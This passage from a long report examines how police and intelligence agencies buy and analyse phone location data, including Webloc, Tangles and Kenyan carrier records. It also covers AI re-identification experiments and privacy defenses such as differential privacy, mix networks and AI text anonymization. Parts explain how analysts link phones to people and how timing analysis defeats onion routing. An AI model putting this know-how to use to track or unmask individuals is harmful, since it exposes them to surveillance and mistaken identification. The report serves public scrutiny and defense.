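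The results are codes, and the analyst has to work out the names. A 2021 proposal to El Salvador's police calls this step vital and suggests identifying people by their homes and workplaces, and sending "ground forces" to places linked to a suspect. It claims to cover 500 million devices, but that counts any device recorded at least once in a month, and many probably left records as sparse as most of those in Utah.

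Penlink told Citizen Lab that Webloc now contains only locations tied to device identifiers, without the ages, genders and interests listed in older documents. It also said its suppliers obtain users' consent and filter out sensitive places. Citizen Lab could not verify that the personal details were gone.

### Who has paid for it

Police forces were buying app location data before generative AI. In 2022 the Associated Press reported that Fog Data Science, a Virginia company, had sold its search tool to nearly two dozen agencies for as little as $7,500 a year. The news site Motherboard reported in 2020 on a contract showing that Babel Street had sold Locate X, the tool used in the New Jersey trial, to the US Secret Service.

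Penlink sells Webloc as an add-on to Tangles, which searches social media and the rest of the web. Buyers have included US Navy and Army units, New York prosecutors and several police forces. Citizen Lab's records for five American buyers include some information on use:

| Buyer | Purchase | Price | Recorded use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE) | Tangles and Webloc, 2025–2026 | Up to $2.3 million | Investigations of "cross-border crimes" |
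| Texas Department of Public Safety | Tangles for 230 users, 2024–2029 | $5.3 million | Seven investigative reports from 2023 and 2024 mention Tangles or its maker |
| Dallas police | Tangles, probably with Webloc, 2025–2028 | $303,963 | Webloc "not widely used" |
| Los Angeles police | Tangles and Webloc, 2022–2023 | Not given | 136 searches in 2022 and 1,319 in 2023, both tools combined |
| Pinal County sheriff, Arizona | Tangles and Webloc, 2022–2023 | About $90,000 | One analyst had used it "a few times" |

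The Texas contract costs about $4,600 per user per year. At the $50 an hour that Bankston and Soltani assumed for an agent's time, the software would have to save each user 92 hours a year to pay for itself. Officers named the tool in seven reports in two years, which suggests that few users saved close to that much time, although officers may also have used it without naming it.

### Immigration and border agencies

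An internal Department of Homeland Security (DHS) document obtained by the news site 404 Media shows that Customs and Border Protection (CBP), a DHS agency, bought data from the online advertising system to follow people's movements. CBP called the project a pilot. Techdirt's *Docs Expose CBP’s Use Of Ad Data To Track People’s Movements* recounts that the department's inspector general later found that CBP and its sister agency ICE had also used such data in real operations.

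The inspector general's September 2023 audit found that all three agencies had bought and used phone location data without first completing the privacy assessments that federal law requires. Villegas Bravo (2024), in *DHS Disregards Internal Policies and Avoids Fourth Amendment Protections*, a commentary for the Electronic Privacy Information Center, adds that the agencies broke their own privacy policies, which were already weak. One CBP official had used the data to track coworkers, with no investigation to justify it.

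CBP told Senator Wyden in 2023 that it would stop buying location data. An ICE spokesperson told the news site FedScoop that ICE had stopped using such data late that year. Jack Poulson, who studies government contracts, argued that irregularities in one contract suggested ICE was getting around its own pause. Whether or not ICE had paused, it was buying location data by September 2025, when it bought Tangles and Webloc. The Immigration Policy Tracking Project (2026) notes that ICE can use both without a warrant.

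ICE agreed to brief Wyden's office about the purchase on February 10, 2026, but canceled the day before without explanation. In March, 72 members of Congress asked the inspector general to investigate again. AI Analytics' *DHS telemetry audit and the policy recommendation that remains open* (2026), a status check from September, found no record of whether a new investigation had begun. The 2023 recommendation for a single department-wide policy was still listed as open, though DHS may have done some work on it. Techdirt thinks CBP has probably resumed buying too, but Citizen Lab did not identify CBP as a Webloc customer.

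### What the FBI director confirmed

At a Senate hearing on March 18, 2026, Wyden asked FBI Director Kash Patel to commit to not buying Americans' location data. Patel did not commit. He said under oath that the bureau does "purchase commercially available information", in line with the Constitution and federal law, and that this "has led to some valuable intelligence for us".

Many people took this as confirmation that the FBI buys location data. The Washington Times (2026) reported it as a reversal, since Patel's predecessor, Christopher Wray, testified in 2023 that the FBI had bought such data in the past but no longer did. A Senate speech published by Senator Ron Wyden's office (2026) also treated it as confirmation. But an FBI spokesperson said that Patel "did not state the FBI is purchasing Americans' location data" (FedScoop, *Privacy advocates sound alarm on 'data broker loophole'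 used by FBI*, 2026).

The spokesperson is right about the wording, but Patel's testimony is still firm evidence that the FBI buys and uses commercial data. Because Patel was asked specifically about location data, his answer also strongly suggests that the purchases include it. The spokesperson didn't say the bureau had stopped buying such data, and the FBI didn't directly answer FedScoop's questions about whether anyone audits the purchases.

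### The case for buying, and the results

At the same hearing, Tom Cotton, a Republican senator from Arkansas, defended the purchases, arguing that if anyone else can buy the data, the FBI should be free to use it to find a child molester or a cartel leader. Advisers to the Office of the Director of National Intelligence, which oversees US spy agencies, made a broader case in a report that the government later declassified (ODNI, 2022). According to CBS News, they wrote that losing certain datasets would put the agencies at a "significant disadvantage" to foreign adversaries. They also warned that the same data could identify people who attend protests or take part in religious activities.

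The argument about adversaries is reasonable, since Central Command has reported them using commercial location data against American personnel, but it shows only that the data can be useful. Penlink says its customers use its products to find kidnapped children, fight human and drug trafficking and identify possible terrorist threats. It did not tell Citizen Lab how many such cases there were, and Patel gave no example of the "valuable intelligence".

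In Tucson, Arizona, police searched advertising data for phones that had been near a series of thefts and burglaries, including thefts of thousands of dollars' worth of cigarettes. The search led them to a bar where the suspect worked, an apartment where the phones went after each crime, and a woman who turned out to be the suspect's former girlfriend. The method suited this case because few phones other than the thieves' were likely to have been near every crime scene. The case is also a rare official record of police using advertising data to find someone close to a suspect.

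Police in Goliad County, Texas, were looking for a driver they suspected of carrying undocumented immigrants, and had a store receipt connected with the vehicle. An analyst used Webloc to find six phones that had been at both the store and an immigration checkpoint. If only one belonged to the driver, the other five belonged to passengers or to people who happened to stop at both places. Sheriff Roy Boyd didn't tell the Texas Observer, which investigated the case, whether the leads produced an arrest.

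The same reporter contacted 80 public defender offices and a network of more than 60 immigration lawyers, and none could point to a court record that mentioned Tangles. An ACLU lawyer concluded that either the tool was a waste of money or the authorities were hiding its use from the courts. Officers may instead have used it for early leads, confirmed them by other means and cited only the later evidence. In all three cases, defense lawyers could not have checked the data for mistakes.

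### Misuse and mistaken identity

The CBP official's tracking of coworkers is the clearest documented abuse of bought location data. In other cases, officials used a tool beyond its original purpose. Tucson police bought Tangles and Webloc for sex trafficking investigations, with money from a state border security fund, and later used the system to monitor protests during visits by presidential and vice-presidential candidates. In 2020, DHS used Tangles to compile dossiers on Black Lives Matter protesters in Portland, Oregon, according to an internal report that Wyden published. Those dossiers probably relied more on social media than on phone locations, since Tangles focuses on public posts.

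The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits agencies for Congress, found that the rules for surveillance technology at CBP, ICE and the Secret Service did not always address key privacy protections. The agencies also did not have to consult the Department of Homeland Security's civil rights office about bias, so the office's reviews of such technology varied.

The published contracts and audits include no example of an arrest made because bought location data pointed to the wrong phone, but this has happened with data that police obtained by warrant. In December 2018, police in Avondale, Arizona, arrested Jorge Molina for murder after Google's records placed a device signed in to his account near the shooting. He spent nearly a week in jail. The New York Times reported in 2019 that police had since arrested another man, who had sometimes used Molina's car. Advertising data has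 the same weakness, because an ID doesn't show who is holding the device. The mistake about Molina became public partly because there was a warrant and a criminal case. If police used bought data only to choose whom to question, an innocent person might never learn why they were picked.

### Fusion platforms and language models

Agencies joined separate datasets long before they had language models. Palantir, an American data-analysis company, sells a platform called Gotham that combines data such as locations, financial transactions and social media posts. ICE has used another Palantir tool, FALCON-SA, to link government and commercial records and find unknown connections between people and organizations. These tools mainly match records by shared identifiers, such as a name or phone number.

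Just Security's *AI and the Commercial Data Loophole* (2026) argues that language models go further because they can read unsorted reports and posts, draw conclusions about people and answer open-ended questions, such as who is likely to join a protest. Its evidence comes from experiments on text, like those of Lermen and colleagues. With bought location data, models would probably help most with identifying each phone's user, since the advertising ID already links the phone's records.

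The closest thing to a record of agencies buying both location data and AI tools comes from Hungary. In March 2026, one of its security services bought dozens of Tangles licenses, almost two dozen for the generative-AI product CoAnalyst, six for Webloc and fewer than ten for a package called "Full AI". VSquare, an investigative outlet that worked with Citizen Lab, understands that the package adds facial recognition, language processing and automated insights to Tangles. The findings rest on anonymous sources and documents, some of which Citizen Lab reviewed. The license counts don't show whether analysts used the AI on Webloc's location data. According to Salon's *US government ramps up mass surveillance with help of AI tech*, DHS has also spent millions of dollars on AI software that detects sentiment and emotion in people's posts.

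In May 2026, the Pentagon announced deals with SpaceX, OpenAI, Google, NVIDIA, Reflection, Microsoft, Amazon Web Services and Oracle to run their AI on its classified networks for "lawful operational use". The phrase doesn't specify which tasks or data the models will handle. Anthropic had lost its place after refusing to drop its limits on domestic surveillance and autonomous weapons. The Pentagon's chief technology officer said no extra limits were needed because law and policy already bar mass surveillance of Americans.

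Just Security replies that the Pentagon doesn't count its purchases of commercial data as surveillance. The Defense Intelligence Agency has received phone location data that includes devices in the United States, and several military branches have reportedly bought access to a database of internet traffic that grows by more than 100 billion records a day. Just Security argues that nothing in the deals would prevent the military from running a language model on this data, but it doesn't describe a case in which the military did so.

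It also argues that analysts have a reason to accept a model's output too readily, because they may expect more blame for ignoring a real threat than for investigating a false one. That is plausible, and an Israeli officer similarly described the review of Lavender's targets as a "rubber stamp."

### British intelligence agencies

*Artificial Intelligence Agencies*, published in November 2026 by the British campaign group Privacy International, examines how intelligence agencies use AI, focusing on the United Kingdom. It concludes that the agencies "appear" to use AI to make sense of large amounts of public and private data. It says the AI can "likely" map relationships, track and predict movement, and identify targets.

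The wording is cautious because the intelligence agencies work in secret, and Privacy International had to rely on leaked documents, procurement requests, policy papers and officials' speeches. In 2024 the heads of the CIA and MI6, Britain's foreign intelligence service, wrote that their agencies used AI for tasks from summarizing to finding key information in "a sea of data". In July 2025 the British government gave its National Security Strategic Investment Fund another £330 million over four years for technologies with both civilian and security uses, which may include AI. The Financial Times reported in 2021 that Amazon was to host data for the intelligence agencies.

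All this shows that the agencies have money, computing capacity and an interest in AI, but not that they use AI to find people through location or phone data. Privacy International predicts that AI may change surveillance as much as the spread of the unencrypted internet did in the 1990s, but the inquiry contains no measurements to support this. Attempts to get more direct evidence have mostly failed. Europol, the EU's police agency, confirmed to Citizen Lab that it held information on Webloc but refused to release it.

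### Kenya's phone-company records

Kenya's police rely on the phone company's own records, which can be far more complete than app data. In October 2024, the Kenyan newspaper Nation reported that the British company Neural Technologies had installed software inside Safaricom, Kenya's largest phone operator. The software reportedly gave security services virtually unrestricted access to call data in real time. Neural Technologies did not respond to the newspaper's questions.

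Shabibi (2026), in *Telecoms, Ubiquitous Surveillance and State Crime*, describes the Kenyan case as part of a wider trend of police using tools first developed for military intelligence and increasingly adding machine learning to them. These tools chart who contacts whom (link analysis), send alerts when phones come near each other, and track past and current locations. Shabibi argues that human rights groups have concentrated on spyware, which is rare and expensive, even though police can get what they need on most targets from phone networks. People can't easily avoid these networks because they need a phone for mobile banking and public services.

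If police access is as broad as Nation reported, it includes the records of a target's contacts, which greatly improved the accuracy of Creţu and colleagues' model. But Kenyan police would rarely need such a model, because a phone company already knows which number belongs to which customer. Police could identify a suspect's driver or brother from the call log.

Kenya's national human rights commission counted more than 80 abductions and forced disappearances after the protests of mid-2024, according to Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Kenya* (2025). Activists accused Safaricom of sharing data that helped state agents find the victims, which the company denied. Such claims are hard to prove. An earlier Privacy International study, whose interviewees included 32 current or recent police, military and intelligence officers, found that the evidence of spying on activists and journalists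 was anecdotal and hard to separate from the work of human informers, who are cheaper and more common.

Phone records could help settle individual cases, but critics say police control those too. In an open letter published by the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre, two Kenyan rights groups alleged that when a court asked for records that might implicate security forces, Safaricom left it to police officers attached to the company to extract them. They also alleged that Safaricom had certified records that showed signs of falsification. The sources on Kenya are not fully independent of one another, because the letter was a response to the newspaper's investigation, Shabibi draws on their own journalism in Kenya, and one of the two rights groups is the publishing partner for Shabibi's study.

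### Searches, errors and the number of people examined

The Los Angeles police figures are among the few published counts of searches. Searches rose from 136 to 1,319, but the first figure may cover only part of a year because the contract began in 2022. The number of searches is also a poor guide to the number of people affected, because a search may return anything from a single phone to every phone at a football match. Sherman (2026), in *Where Is Federal Law Enforcement’s Data-Buying Transparency?*, reports that in September 2026 ODNI published its first report on the intelligence agencies' data purchases, with statistics on how much sensitive data they buy and some of their spending. Sherman wants Congress to require the same of federal law enforcement. Those figures wouldn't show how many people analysts had looked up.

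To calculate precision, an auditor would need to know how many phones each search returned, how many of their owners police investigated and how many turned out to be relevant. The Goliad County sheriff disclosed only the first of those numbers. Recall would be harder to measure, because police would also have to identify offenders the tool missed, including those who left their phones at home.

There is also no published count showing whether AI has led agencies to examine more people. A Vietnam War program gives some sense of the staff this work once required. The US Army had about 1,500 agents watching civil rights and antiwar groups, and it kept files on at least 100,000 Americans, or about 67 per agent. At the price in the Swiss experiment, AI agents could try to identify 100,000 people from their location data for about $224,000. The comparison is rough because the Army's agents also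 infiltrated groups, and the AI agents identified fewer than half of the volunteers. But it suggests that staff costs limit such a program less than they once did.

Overseers could check whether any agency has used AI this way. In June 2026 the European think tank interface recommended that they regularly review the logs of intelligence services that buy data, and demand more detailed information from those services. In Hungary, for instance, they could compare how many people each analyst looked up before and after the agencies received CoAnalyst.

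## Technical defenses and how they perform

Reviewing an agency's search logs can expose misuse, but only after someone has run the search. Technical defenses work earlier, by leaving less data to search or by making that data harder to link to a person. How much they help depends on who is seeking the data. Someone who buys commercial data sees what apps and ad auctions release. An intruder in a phone network or camera system sees what passes through it or what the operator has stored. A state that can compel companies to hand over data gets whatever they keep, usually with the customer's name attached.

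### Not keeping the data

Google's Location History is the best documented case of a company giving up data that the police wanted. Google received its first geofence warrant in 2016, 982 in 2018 and more than 11,000 in 2020, according to the U.S. Supreme Court. Each warrant made Google search the records of everyone who had the service switched on, 592 million people in October 2018, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Reverse Warrants and the Fourth Amendment* (2026).

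Google (2026) told the Supreme Court in a brief that by July 2025 it had deleted users' location history from its servers or moved it to their devices, and that it can no longer answer geofence warrants for that data. Users can still back up their history to Google's servers, but Reason's *Controversial Geofence Warrants Face Supreme Court Challenge* (2026) says Google encrypts the backups so that it can't read them. By default, the history is now deleted after three months instead of 18.

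No one outside Google has published a check of these claims, and the Court wrote only that the change "apparently insulates" the data from geofence warrants. But Google has strong reasons not to mislead the Supreme Court, and it had been resisting such warrants for years. It has objected to more than 3,000 since 2022, and in over 2,500 of those cases the police never replied.

An intruder in Google's systems would no longer find a central store of everyone's movements, and would have to break into phones one at a time. Police can still search a phone they have seized. The change does not stop buyers of commercial data, whose records come from other apps.

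It also doesn't stop the police from asking another company. Apple reported only 36 geofence warrants in 2022 and 26 in 2023, so it could hardly replace Google. Phone companies are more useful to the police. The law professor Matthew Tokson, quoted in EPIC's *US Supreme Court Hears Whether Smartphone Location Data Warrants Infringe Users’ Privacy* (2026), says the government increasingly tries to get location data directly from them. One method is a tower dump, a list of every phone that connected to a particular tower during a set time. The table compares figures from Verizon's *US Transparency Report* (2024) and *United States Transparency Report* (2025, 2026).

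| First half of | Orders for tower dumps | Warrants or orders for location data |
|---|---|---|
| 2024 | 5,214 | 23,394 |
| 2025 | 6,426 | 27,532 |
| 2026 | 6,600 | 29,197 |

Tower dumps rose 23% in the year before Google finished its move and only 3% in the year after, so the figures don't show police switching to Verizon once Google's data was gone. Some may have switched earlier, because Google had announced the change in December 2023. AT&T's *Transparency Report* lists another 7,613 tower demands in the second half of 2025, which led to 29,997 searches covering an average of 1 hour and 18 minutes. AT&T doesn't track how many phone numbers it handed over.

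A tower dump is much less precise than the geofence warrant in the *Chatrie* case. A tower covers roughly five to 150 times the area of the 150-meter circle police drew around the credit union. But a tower dump includes every phone on the network in that area, while Google's data covered only people who had turned on Location History. A 2026 advisory from the National Association of Criminal Defense Lawyers describes "area dumps", in which carriers use signal-timing data to imitate a geofence search. These searches don't require anyone to opt in and can include many thousands of additional phones.

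### Removing the identifier

Without an advertising ID, brokers find it harder to link a phone's location points from different apps. If an iPhone user refuses an app's tracking request, the app gets a string of zeros instead of the ID. Android users can delete the ID in their settings. The closest thing to a test of Apple's prompt is one firm's estimate from the Locate X trial that purchased data covered a much smaller share of Apple phones than of Android phones. The two kinds of phone differ in other ways too, so the prompt may not explain the whole gap.

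The prompt doesn't stop an app from collecting location, which needs a separate permission. An app that has the location can still send it with the user's account number or the phone's internet address. A buyer can also link records without the missing code by comparing movements, as Ströbl and Kapp did with some success when they grouped GPS trips by person. Resetting the ID is weaker than deleting it, because if an old ID disappears on Tuesday and a new one appears at the same address that night, they probably belong to the same phone.

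Randomized Wi-Fi addresses protect people from whoever runs nearby Wi-Fi sensors. Phones used to broadcast a fixed hardware address while looking for networks, so a shop with a few sensors could recognize returning customers. Modern phones broadcast random addresses instead, and use a different one for each network they join. This does little against tracking systems like Webloc, because an app on the phone collects the names of nearby networks, whatever address the phone broadcasts.

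The US military has been slow to change these settings. The National Security Agency and the government's cybersecurity agency had for years recommended disabling the advertising ID, but Senator Ron Wyden's office reported in May 2026 that it was still active on phones issued by the Defense Department, which was testing a way to disable it. That same month, Central Command gained the ability to switch off location sharing on the phones it manages. The lawmakers who published these findings also want the military to replace browsers designed to facilitate tracking, such as Google Chrome.

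Disabling the ID on military phones would be cheap and would make the data harder for a foreign buyer to use. But the department can manage only the phones it issues, not the personal ones that Wyden and Harrigan suspected were a source of the data still on sale.

### Blurring the data

A data holder can also keep the records but make them less exact, most simply by rounding the coordinates. Rounding to two decimal places locates a phone only to within a square about one kilometer wide. But under the tenth-root rule that de Montjoye and colleagues found, records would have to be about 2¹⁰, or 1,024, times coarser to halve the share of people with a unique record. A company could do this by replacing hours with whole days and making each area 43 times larger, but a traffic planner could then no longer see the morning rush.

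Rounding does so little because a combination of places can be rare even when each place is busy. **k-anonymity** addresses this by requiring each person's record to look the same as those of at least *k* − 1 others. Suppose Tomas was at the port gate on Monday morning and in a fish restaurant in the old town on Wednesday evening. Another phone was at the port's customs office and then in an old-town cinema. If the company releases only the districts, both records read "port, old town", and each person is hidden in a group of two. On Friday, Tomas goes to the stadium and the other person goes to a hospital across town. To keep the two records identical, the company has to replace Friday's location with "somewhere in the city". Every additional day forces another such loss of detail, so the method suits short records better than months of movement. It can also fail without revealing which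 record is whose, because if everybody in Tomas's group visited the same clinic, anyone who knows he is in the group learns that he went there.

Backes and colleagues measured how quickly data loses its usefulness when it is blurred, though their test didn't enforce a minimum group size. They blurred Instagram check-ins in New York by location and by type of place, then ran their program for guessing who was friends with whom. The attacker knew how popular each place was and used that to guess the exact place behind each blurred one. They measured usefulness by how closely a person's spread of visits matched the original, where 1 is a perfect match.

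| Released data | Friends ranked above strangers | Usefulness | Exact places recovered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact places | 79% | 1 | Not applicable |
| 1 km squares, detailed type of place | 77% | 0.57 | 52% |
| 1 km squares, broad type of place | 75% | 0.30 | 23% |
| 10 km squares, detailed type of place | 73% | 0.20 | 14% |
| 10 km squares, broad type of place | 67% | 0.06 | 2% |

The first step removed almost half of the data's usefulness and barely affected the attack. Even in the last row, where the data is nearly worthless, the program scored well above the 50% expected from guessing. Including the type of place helped the program. With 10 km squares and no place types, it scored only about 60%.

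**Differential privacy** doesn't try to hide people in groups. It adds random noise to published results, with a mathematical limit on how much anyone's presence can change them. For any possible result,

P(result with Tomas in the data) ≤ *e*^ε × P(result without him),

and the same holds the other way around. The number ε sets the strength. At 0.1, no result becomes more than about 11% likelier because Tomas is in the data. At 10, the limit is a factor of about 22,000, which is hardly a limit.

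Suppose 40 phones were at a ferry terminal between eight and nine, and a company wants to publish that count with ε = 0.1. The standard method adds noise with an average size of 1/ε, or 10, so the published number might be 33 or 52. But if a person's phone appears in one count every hour, it appears in 720 over a 30-day month. Giving the whole month the same protection requires 720 times as much noise, an average of 7,200 per count. That would make the ferry terminal count useless but change a citywide count of a million phones by less than 1% on average.

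Differential privacy is a strong defense for statistics about large crowds, even against attackers with better AI, because its limit on what the statistics reveal about any one person holds whatever method they use. It can't produce an accurate trail for one phone, which is what Webloc's customers pay for. If the company keeps the original records it uses to compute the counts, an intruder or a court order can still reach them.

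### Defenses inside the phone network

Phone companies can block SS7 location requests with a firewall that checks whether each request makes sense. For example, an operator in another country has no legitimate reason to ask for a phone's location while the phone is on its home network. Firewalls stopped some of the requests aimed at roaming phones in the Middle East before the 2026 war, but logs of blocked requests are poor evidence of a firewall's success rate.

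The hardest requests to block come from a phone's home operator, as the Saudi queries did. A firewall can flag queries sent every 11 minutes as unusually frequent, but the company running it would then have to decide whether to cut off a business partner.

On older mobile networks, a phone sometimes sends its subscriber's permanent identity over the air without encryption, so someone nearby with a fake base station can collect the identities of everyone in a street. A 5G phone can encrypt this identity so that only the home operator can decrypt it. This protects against fake base stations if the operator has turned it on and the phone doesn't fall back to an older network. It doesn't hide the identity from phone companies, because the home operator decrypts it and, when the customer is roaming, passes it to the foreign network. The encryption therefore doesn't protect against an intruder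 inside either network or a government with power over one.

A more ambitious approach is to hide users' identities from the network itself. In Pretty Good Phone Privacy, a design that Paul Schmitt and Barath Raghavan published in 2021, the operator bills customers by name and gives them digital tokens. When a phone connects, it presents a token. The operator can verify that somebody paid for the token but can't tell who. The phone also stops using a permanent identifier, so the network's logs contain no fixed code that could be used to track it.

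The design is an improvement because it leaves less data that a state can compel someone to hand over. It covers mobile data, though, and a customer who wants an ordinary phone number must still be reachable at that number. The design also doesn't change people's habits, and Creţu and colleagues' model could often recognize people by their habits after their codes had changed. A phone with a new identifier every day would be harder to recognize, but if it spends each night in the same cell and each morning outside the same office, an analyst could still link many of its days.

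### Who messages whom

End-to-end encryption, used by apps such as WhatsApp and Signal, prevents the company that carries a message from reading it. The company still has to deliver the message, so its servers handle the recipient's account, the time, the size and the internet addresses of the phones involved. Some services keep very little of this data, but users have to trust that they do, and a state can order a company to start recording it. The phone company sees less, mainly that a phone exchanged data with the app's servers at certain times.

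Onion routing, which the Tor network uses, hides who is talking to whom by sending traffic through several relays, usually three. The sender wraps the data in a layer of encryption for each relay. An intruder in the first relay can see where the data came from but not where it is going, and an intruder in the last can see the destination but not the source. However, Tor passes data on quickly, so someone who can watch both ends can match the timing and volume of the traffic. If a burst leaves Tomas's phone at 18:10:04 and one of the same size reaches his wife's a fraction of a second later, and this happens every evening, the observer can link the two phones despite the encryption. A state that can compel several network operators may be able to watch both ends.

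Mix networks counter timing analysis by having each relay hold messages until it has a batch, then shuffle them and send them out together. With 100 messages in a batch, an observer has a 1% chance of guessing where Tomas's went. But if he writes to his wife every day and 100,000 people use the service, she is among the recipients each time, while any particular stranger has about a 0.1% chance of being one. The expected number of strangers who receive messages from both of the first two batches is 100,000 × 0.001², or 0.1, so after two days she is probably the only candidate left.

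Real mix networks counter this with dummy messages, which phones send whether or not their owners are writing. That works better, but it delays messages, uses more data and battery, and needs many users. Neither approach hides a phone's location from the mobile network.

Hiding the sender also helps less if the message identifies them. *Can Prompt Anonymity Protect Your Identity From LLM Providers?* (2026) considers people who reach an AI chatbot through a proxy that hides their account. The AI company can still read the prompts and may be able to link them to a known person by writing style. Prompts are often too short for this to be easy, but a model comparing thousands of them would have more evidence.

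### Other people's records

Most of these defenses protect only the person who uses them, so the director's precautions don't protect Tomas's phone. Even when many other people take precautions, exposure falls slowly. By the exposure formula, halving an attacker's share of phones from 10% to 5% would lower the chance that a person with 20 contacts is visible only from 88% to 64%, and at a 1% share the chance would still be 18%. One person's caution therefore matters much less than a change that reaches nearly everyone, such as Apple making its tracking prompt the default.

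Other people's posts can also reveal a meeting, without any hacking. *Preserving Co-Location Privacy in Geo-Social Networks* (Camilli, 2018) gives the example of Alice and Bob, secret lovers who meet in a pub. At 12:02 a friend posts about having just met Bob there, and at 12:10 someone else posts the same about Alice. Neither lover posts anything, but anyone who sees both posts can work out that they were together.

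Camilli proposes letting users set rules, such as not revealing that Alice was within 50 meters of Bob in the evening. If a post would break a rule, the service enlarges the area shown until the post no longer proves what the rule was meant to hide. But enforcing a rule can also reveal information. Bob's suspicious wife, Mary, could try to publish a false post placing herself with both of them. If the service refused to show an exact location, that would suggest to her that Alice or Bob had something to hide. To prevent this, Camilli would let users name people like Mary, whose posts the service would then leave unchanged. The method would work only on a platform that enforced everyone's rules, and the paper doesn't test it on real posts.

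A phone that goes silent can be just as revealing. SKYNET's analysts looked for people who often switched off their phones, and the police in Milan found the CIA team partly through SIM cards that went dead within days. Suppose that 30 phones spend every working day at the shipping company, and only Tomas's goes dark, every second Thursday from two until four. An analyst can use the gap to choose which afternoons to check on street cameras, though it doesn't show where he went. If all 30 employees left their phones in a locker every Thursday, his phone wouldn't stand out. A rule works best when it covers everybody around the person at risk, all the time. Iran's ban on guards' phones came closer to this than most precautions, and Israeli officials admitted that it hurt them for a while.

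### Hiding friendships in location data

Besides blurring, Backes and colleagues tested two defenses against their friend-finding program, again on New York check-ins. One deleted some check-ins at random, and the other replaced some with false ones. To keep the false places believable, they took a random walk from the user through the network of people and places and used the place where it ended. A walk of 15 steps gave the best balance.

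Deleting check-ins and replacing them both required changing much of the data. The program's score fell below 70% only when 80% of the check-ins were deleted or half were replaced. When 90% were changed, deletion lowered the score to 59% and replacement to 54%, close to guessing. Deletion left the remaining data more accurate, so the two defenses worked about equally well for a given loss of usefulness, and both worked much better than blurring.

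The comparison was somewhat unfair to blurring, because the researchers gave the attacker extra knowledge only in that case. An attacker who learned to spot implausible check-ins might undo part of the replacement. The test also dates from 2017, and newer models such as TraXion are better at finding friends. More importantly, the researchers changed everybody's check-ins at once. The company that holds the data could do that, but the test didn't examine what happens when a single user deletes 80% of their own check-ins.

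### Rewriting text against AI searches

The usual defense against AI agents identifying people from their writing is to remove names. Wen and Li tested this and several stronger defenses on the same 143 fictional interviews they used to test an instruction not to identify people. The table shows how often the 12 setups named the right person.

| Change to the interview | Text changed | Average of 12 setups | Best setup |
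|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 75.1% | 97.2% |
| Names masked by standard software | 0.42% | 62.0% | 85.3% |
| Names masked, then text paraphrased | 1.50% | 45.9% | 65.7% |
| Identifying passages deleted | 2.64% | 35.1% | 55.9% |
| True details replaced with false ones | 0.85% | 34.2% | 56.6% |

Masking names did little because most of the identifying information was in ordinary phrases, such as a job description combined with a project and a period of years. The researchers trained a small model to find such passages, using records of what the attackers had searched for. Deleting the passages it found worked about as well as inserting false details.

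Adding false details kept every setup from identifying the interviewee in 44 of the 143 interviews. In others, some of the reasoning models detected the contradictions but treated them as transcription errors and kept the right name. False details also make the text partly untrue, which would make most research interviews unusable. A misled attacker may also accuse the wrong person. In the undefended tests, when the right name was in a model's search results but the model chose wrongly, it named a specific other person 82% of the time.

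The last column matters more than the average to anyone deciding whether to publish an interview, because an attacker can use the best model. No defense in the test got the risk in that column below half.

*LLM Anonymization Against Agentic Re-Identification* (Li, Wen and Li, 2026) describes a more careful method, AURA, which performed better. First, an AI agent with web search looks for whatever could identify the speaker. A model then masks the passages that reveal it and writes several replacements for each. Finally, the system checks the candidate versions for leaks and, among equally safe ones, chooses the one that loses the least content.

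They tested it with three attacker models on 53 real interviews that they had already linked to a person or a small group. The last column shows how many combinations of facts about the speaker and what they said could still be recovered from the rewritten text.

| Method | Interviews identified, out of 53 | Content kept |
|---|---|---|
| Names masked by standard software | 26 to 40 | 96% |
| One request to a model, with detailed instructions | 23 to 33 | 97% |
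| Earlier AI method that rewrites repeatedly | 10 to 12 | 66% |
| AURA, with identifying details chosen for each interview | 0 to 7 | 72% to 76% |
| Differential privacy, strictest setting | 0 | 0% |
| Differential privacy, loosest setting | 4 to 10 | 59% |

The differential privacy result shows that the method is poorly suited to individual records. The software replaces words one at a time with random but related ones, and at the strictest setting it protected the text by turning it into gibberish. Even that setting was ε = 10 for each word, where the formal limit is a factor of 22,000.

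AURA has no mathematical guarantee. Zero identifications out of 53 is compatible with a true rate of up to about 6%, and seven out of 53 is 13%. The attacks used GPT-5.1, GPT-5.4-mini and Gemini 3 Flash, all weaker than the best models available now, and published text stays online, where future models can search it. But running the attack before releasing anything is a sound idea, and it would apply to location data too. A company could run agents like those in the Swiss experiment on its own dataset, see whom they could name, and remove the details that identified those people. The agents in Switzerland relied on homes and workplaces, so the company would probably have to remove most of what makes the data valuable to a broker.

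### Which defense works against whom

The table rates each defense by how it works and by test results where they exist. A defense that changes only the data a company releases gives no protection against an intruder or a state as long as the company keeps the original data.

| Defense | Buyer of commercial data | Intruder in a phone network or camera system | State that can compel companies |
|---|---|---|---|
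| Location history kept on the phone | No effect on other apps' data | No effect on tower or camera records | Stops geofence warrants to Google, but carriers can still answer |
| Advertising ID disabled | Partial; movements can still link the records | None | Little |
| Randomized Wi-Fi addresses | Good against sensors, little against apps | None | Little |
| Coarser locations or k-anonymity | Weak unless the data is nearly useless | None if originals remain | None if originals remain |
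| Differential privacy | Strong for counts of large crowds, unusable for individual trails | None if originals remain | None if originals remain |
| SS7 firewall | Not relevant | Blocks some requests, but rarely the home operator's | None |
| 5G identity concealment | Not relevant | Good against fake base stations, none against an intruder inside | None |
| Billing separated from network identity | Not relevant | Partial; habits can still identify people | Partial, for the same reason |
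| End-to-end encryption | Not relevant | Protects content, not contacts or location | Protects content, not contacts or location |
| Onion routing and mix networks | Little | Good against an intruder at one point | Weaker if the state can watch both ends |
| Phone left behind | Good for one's own records, none for associates' | Cameras and associates' phones remain | Cameras and associates' phones remain |
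| Text rewritten with AI | Partial, and weaker against better models | None if originals remain | None if originals remain |

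## Legal limits on collecting, buying and using the data

Most technical defenses fail against a government that can order companies to hand over their records, so the main limits on such a government are legal. Each rule binds only certain people or organizations. For example, a constitutional ban on unreasonable searches does not apply to a data broker, and fining an American broker does not restrain Iranian intelligence.

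### When American police need a warrant

The Fourth Amendment to the US Constitution forbids unreasonable searches. To search for evidence of a crime, police generally need a warrant from a judge, who must find probable cause (a fair probability that the search will turn up evidence) and specify what the police may search. If what the police do doesn't count as a "search", the amendment requires neither a warrant nor probable cause, so most legal disputes over metadata are about what counts as a search.

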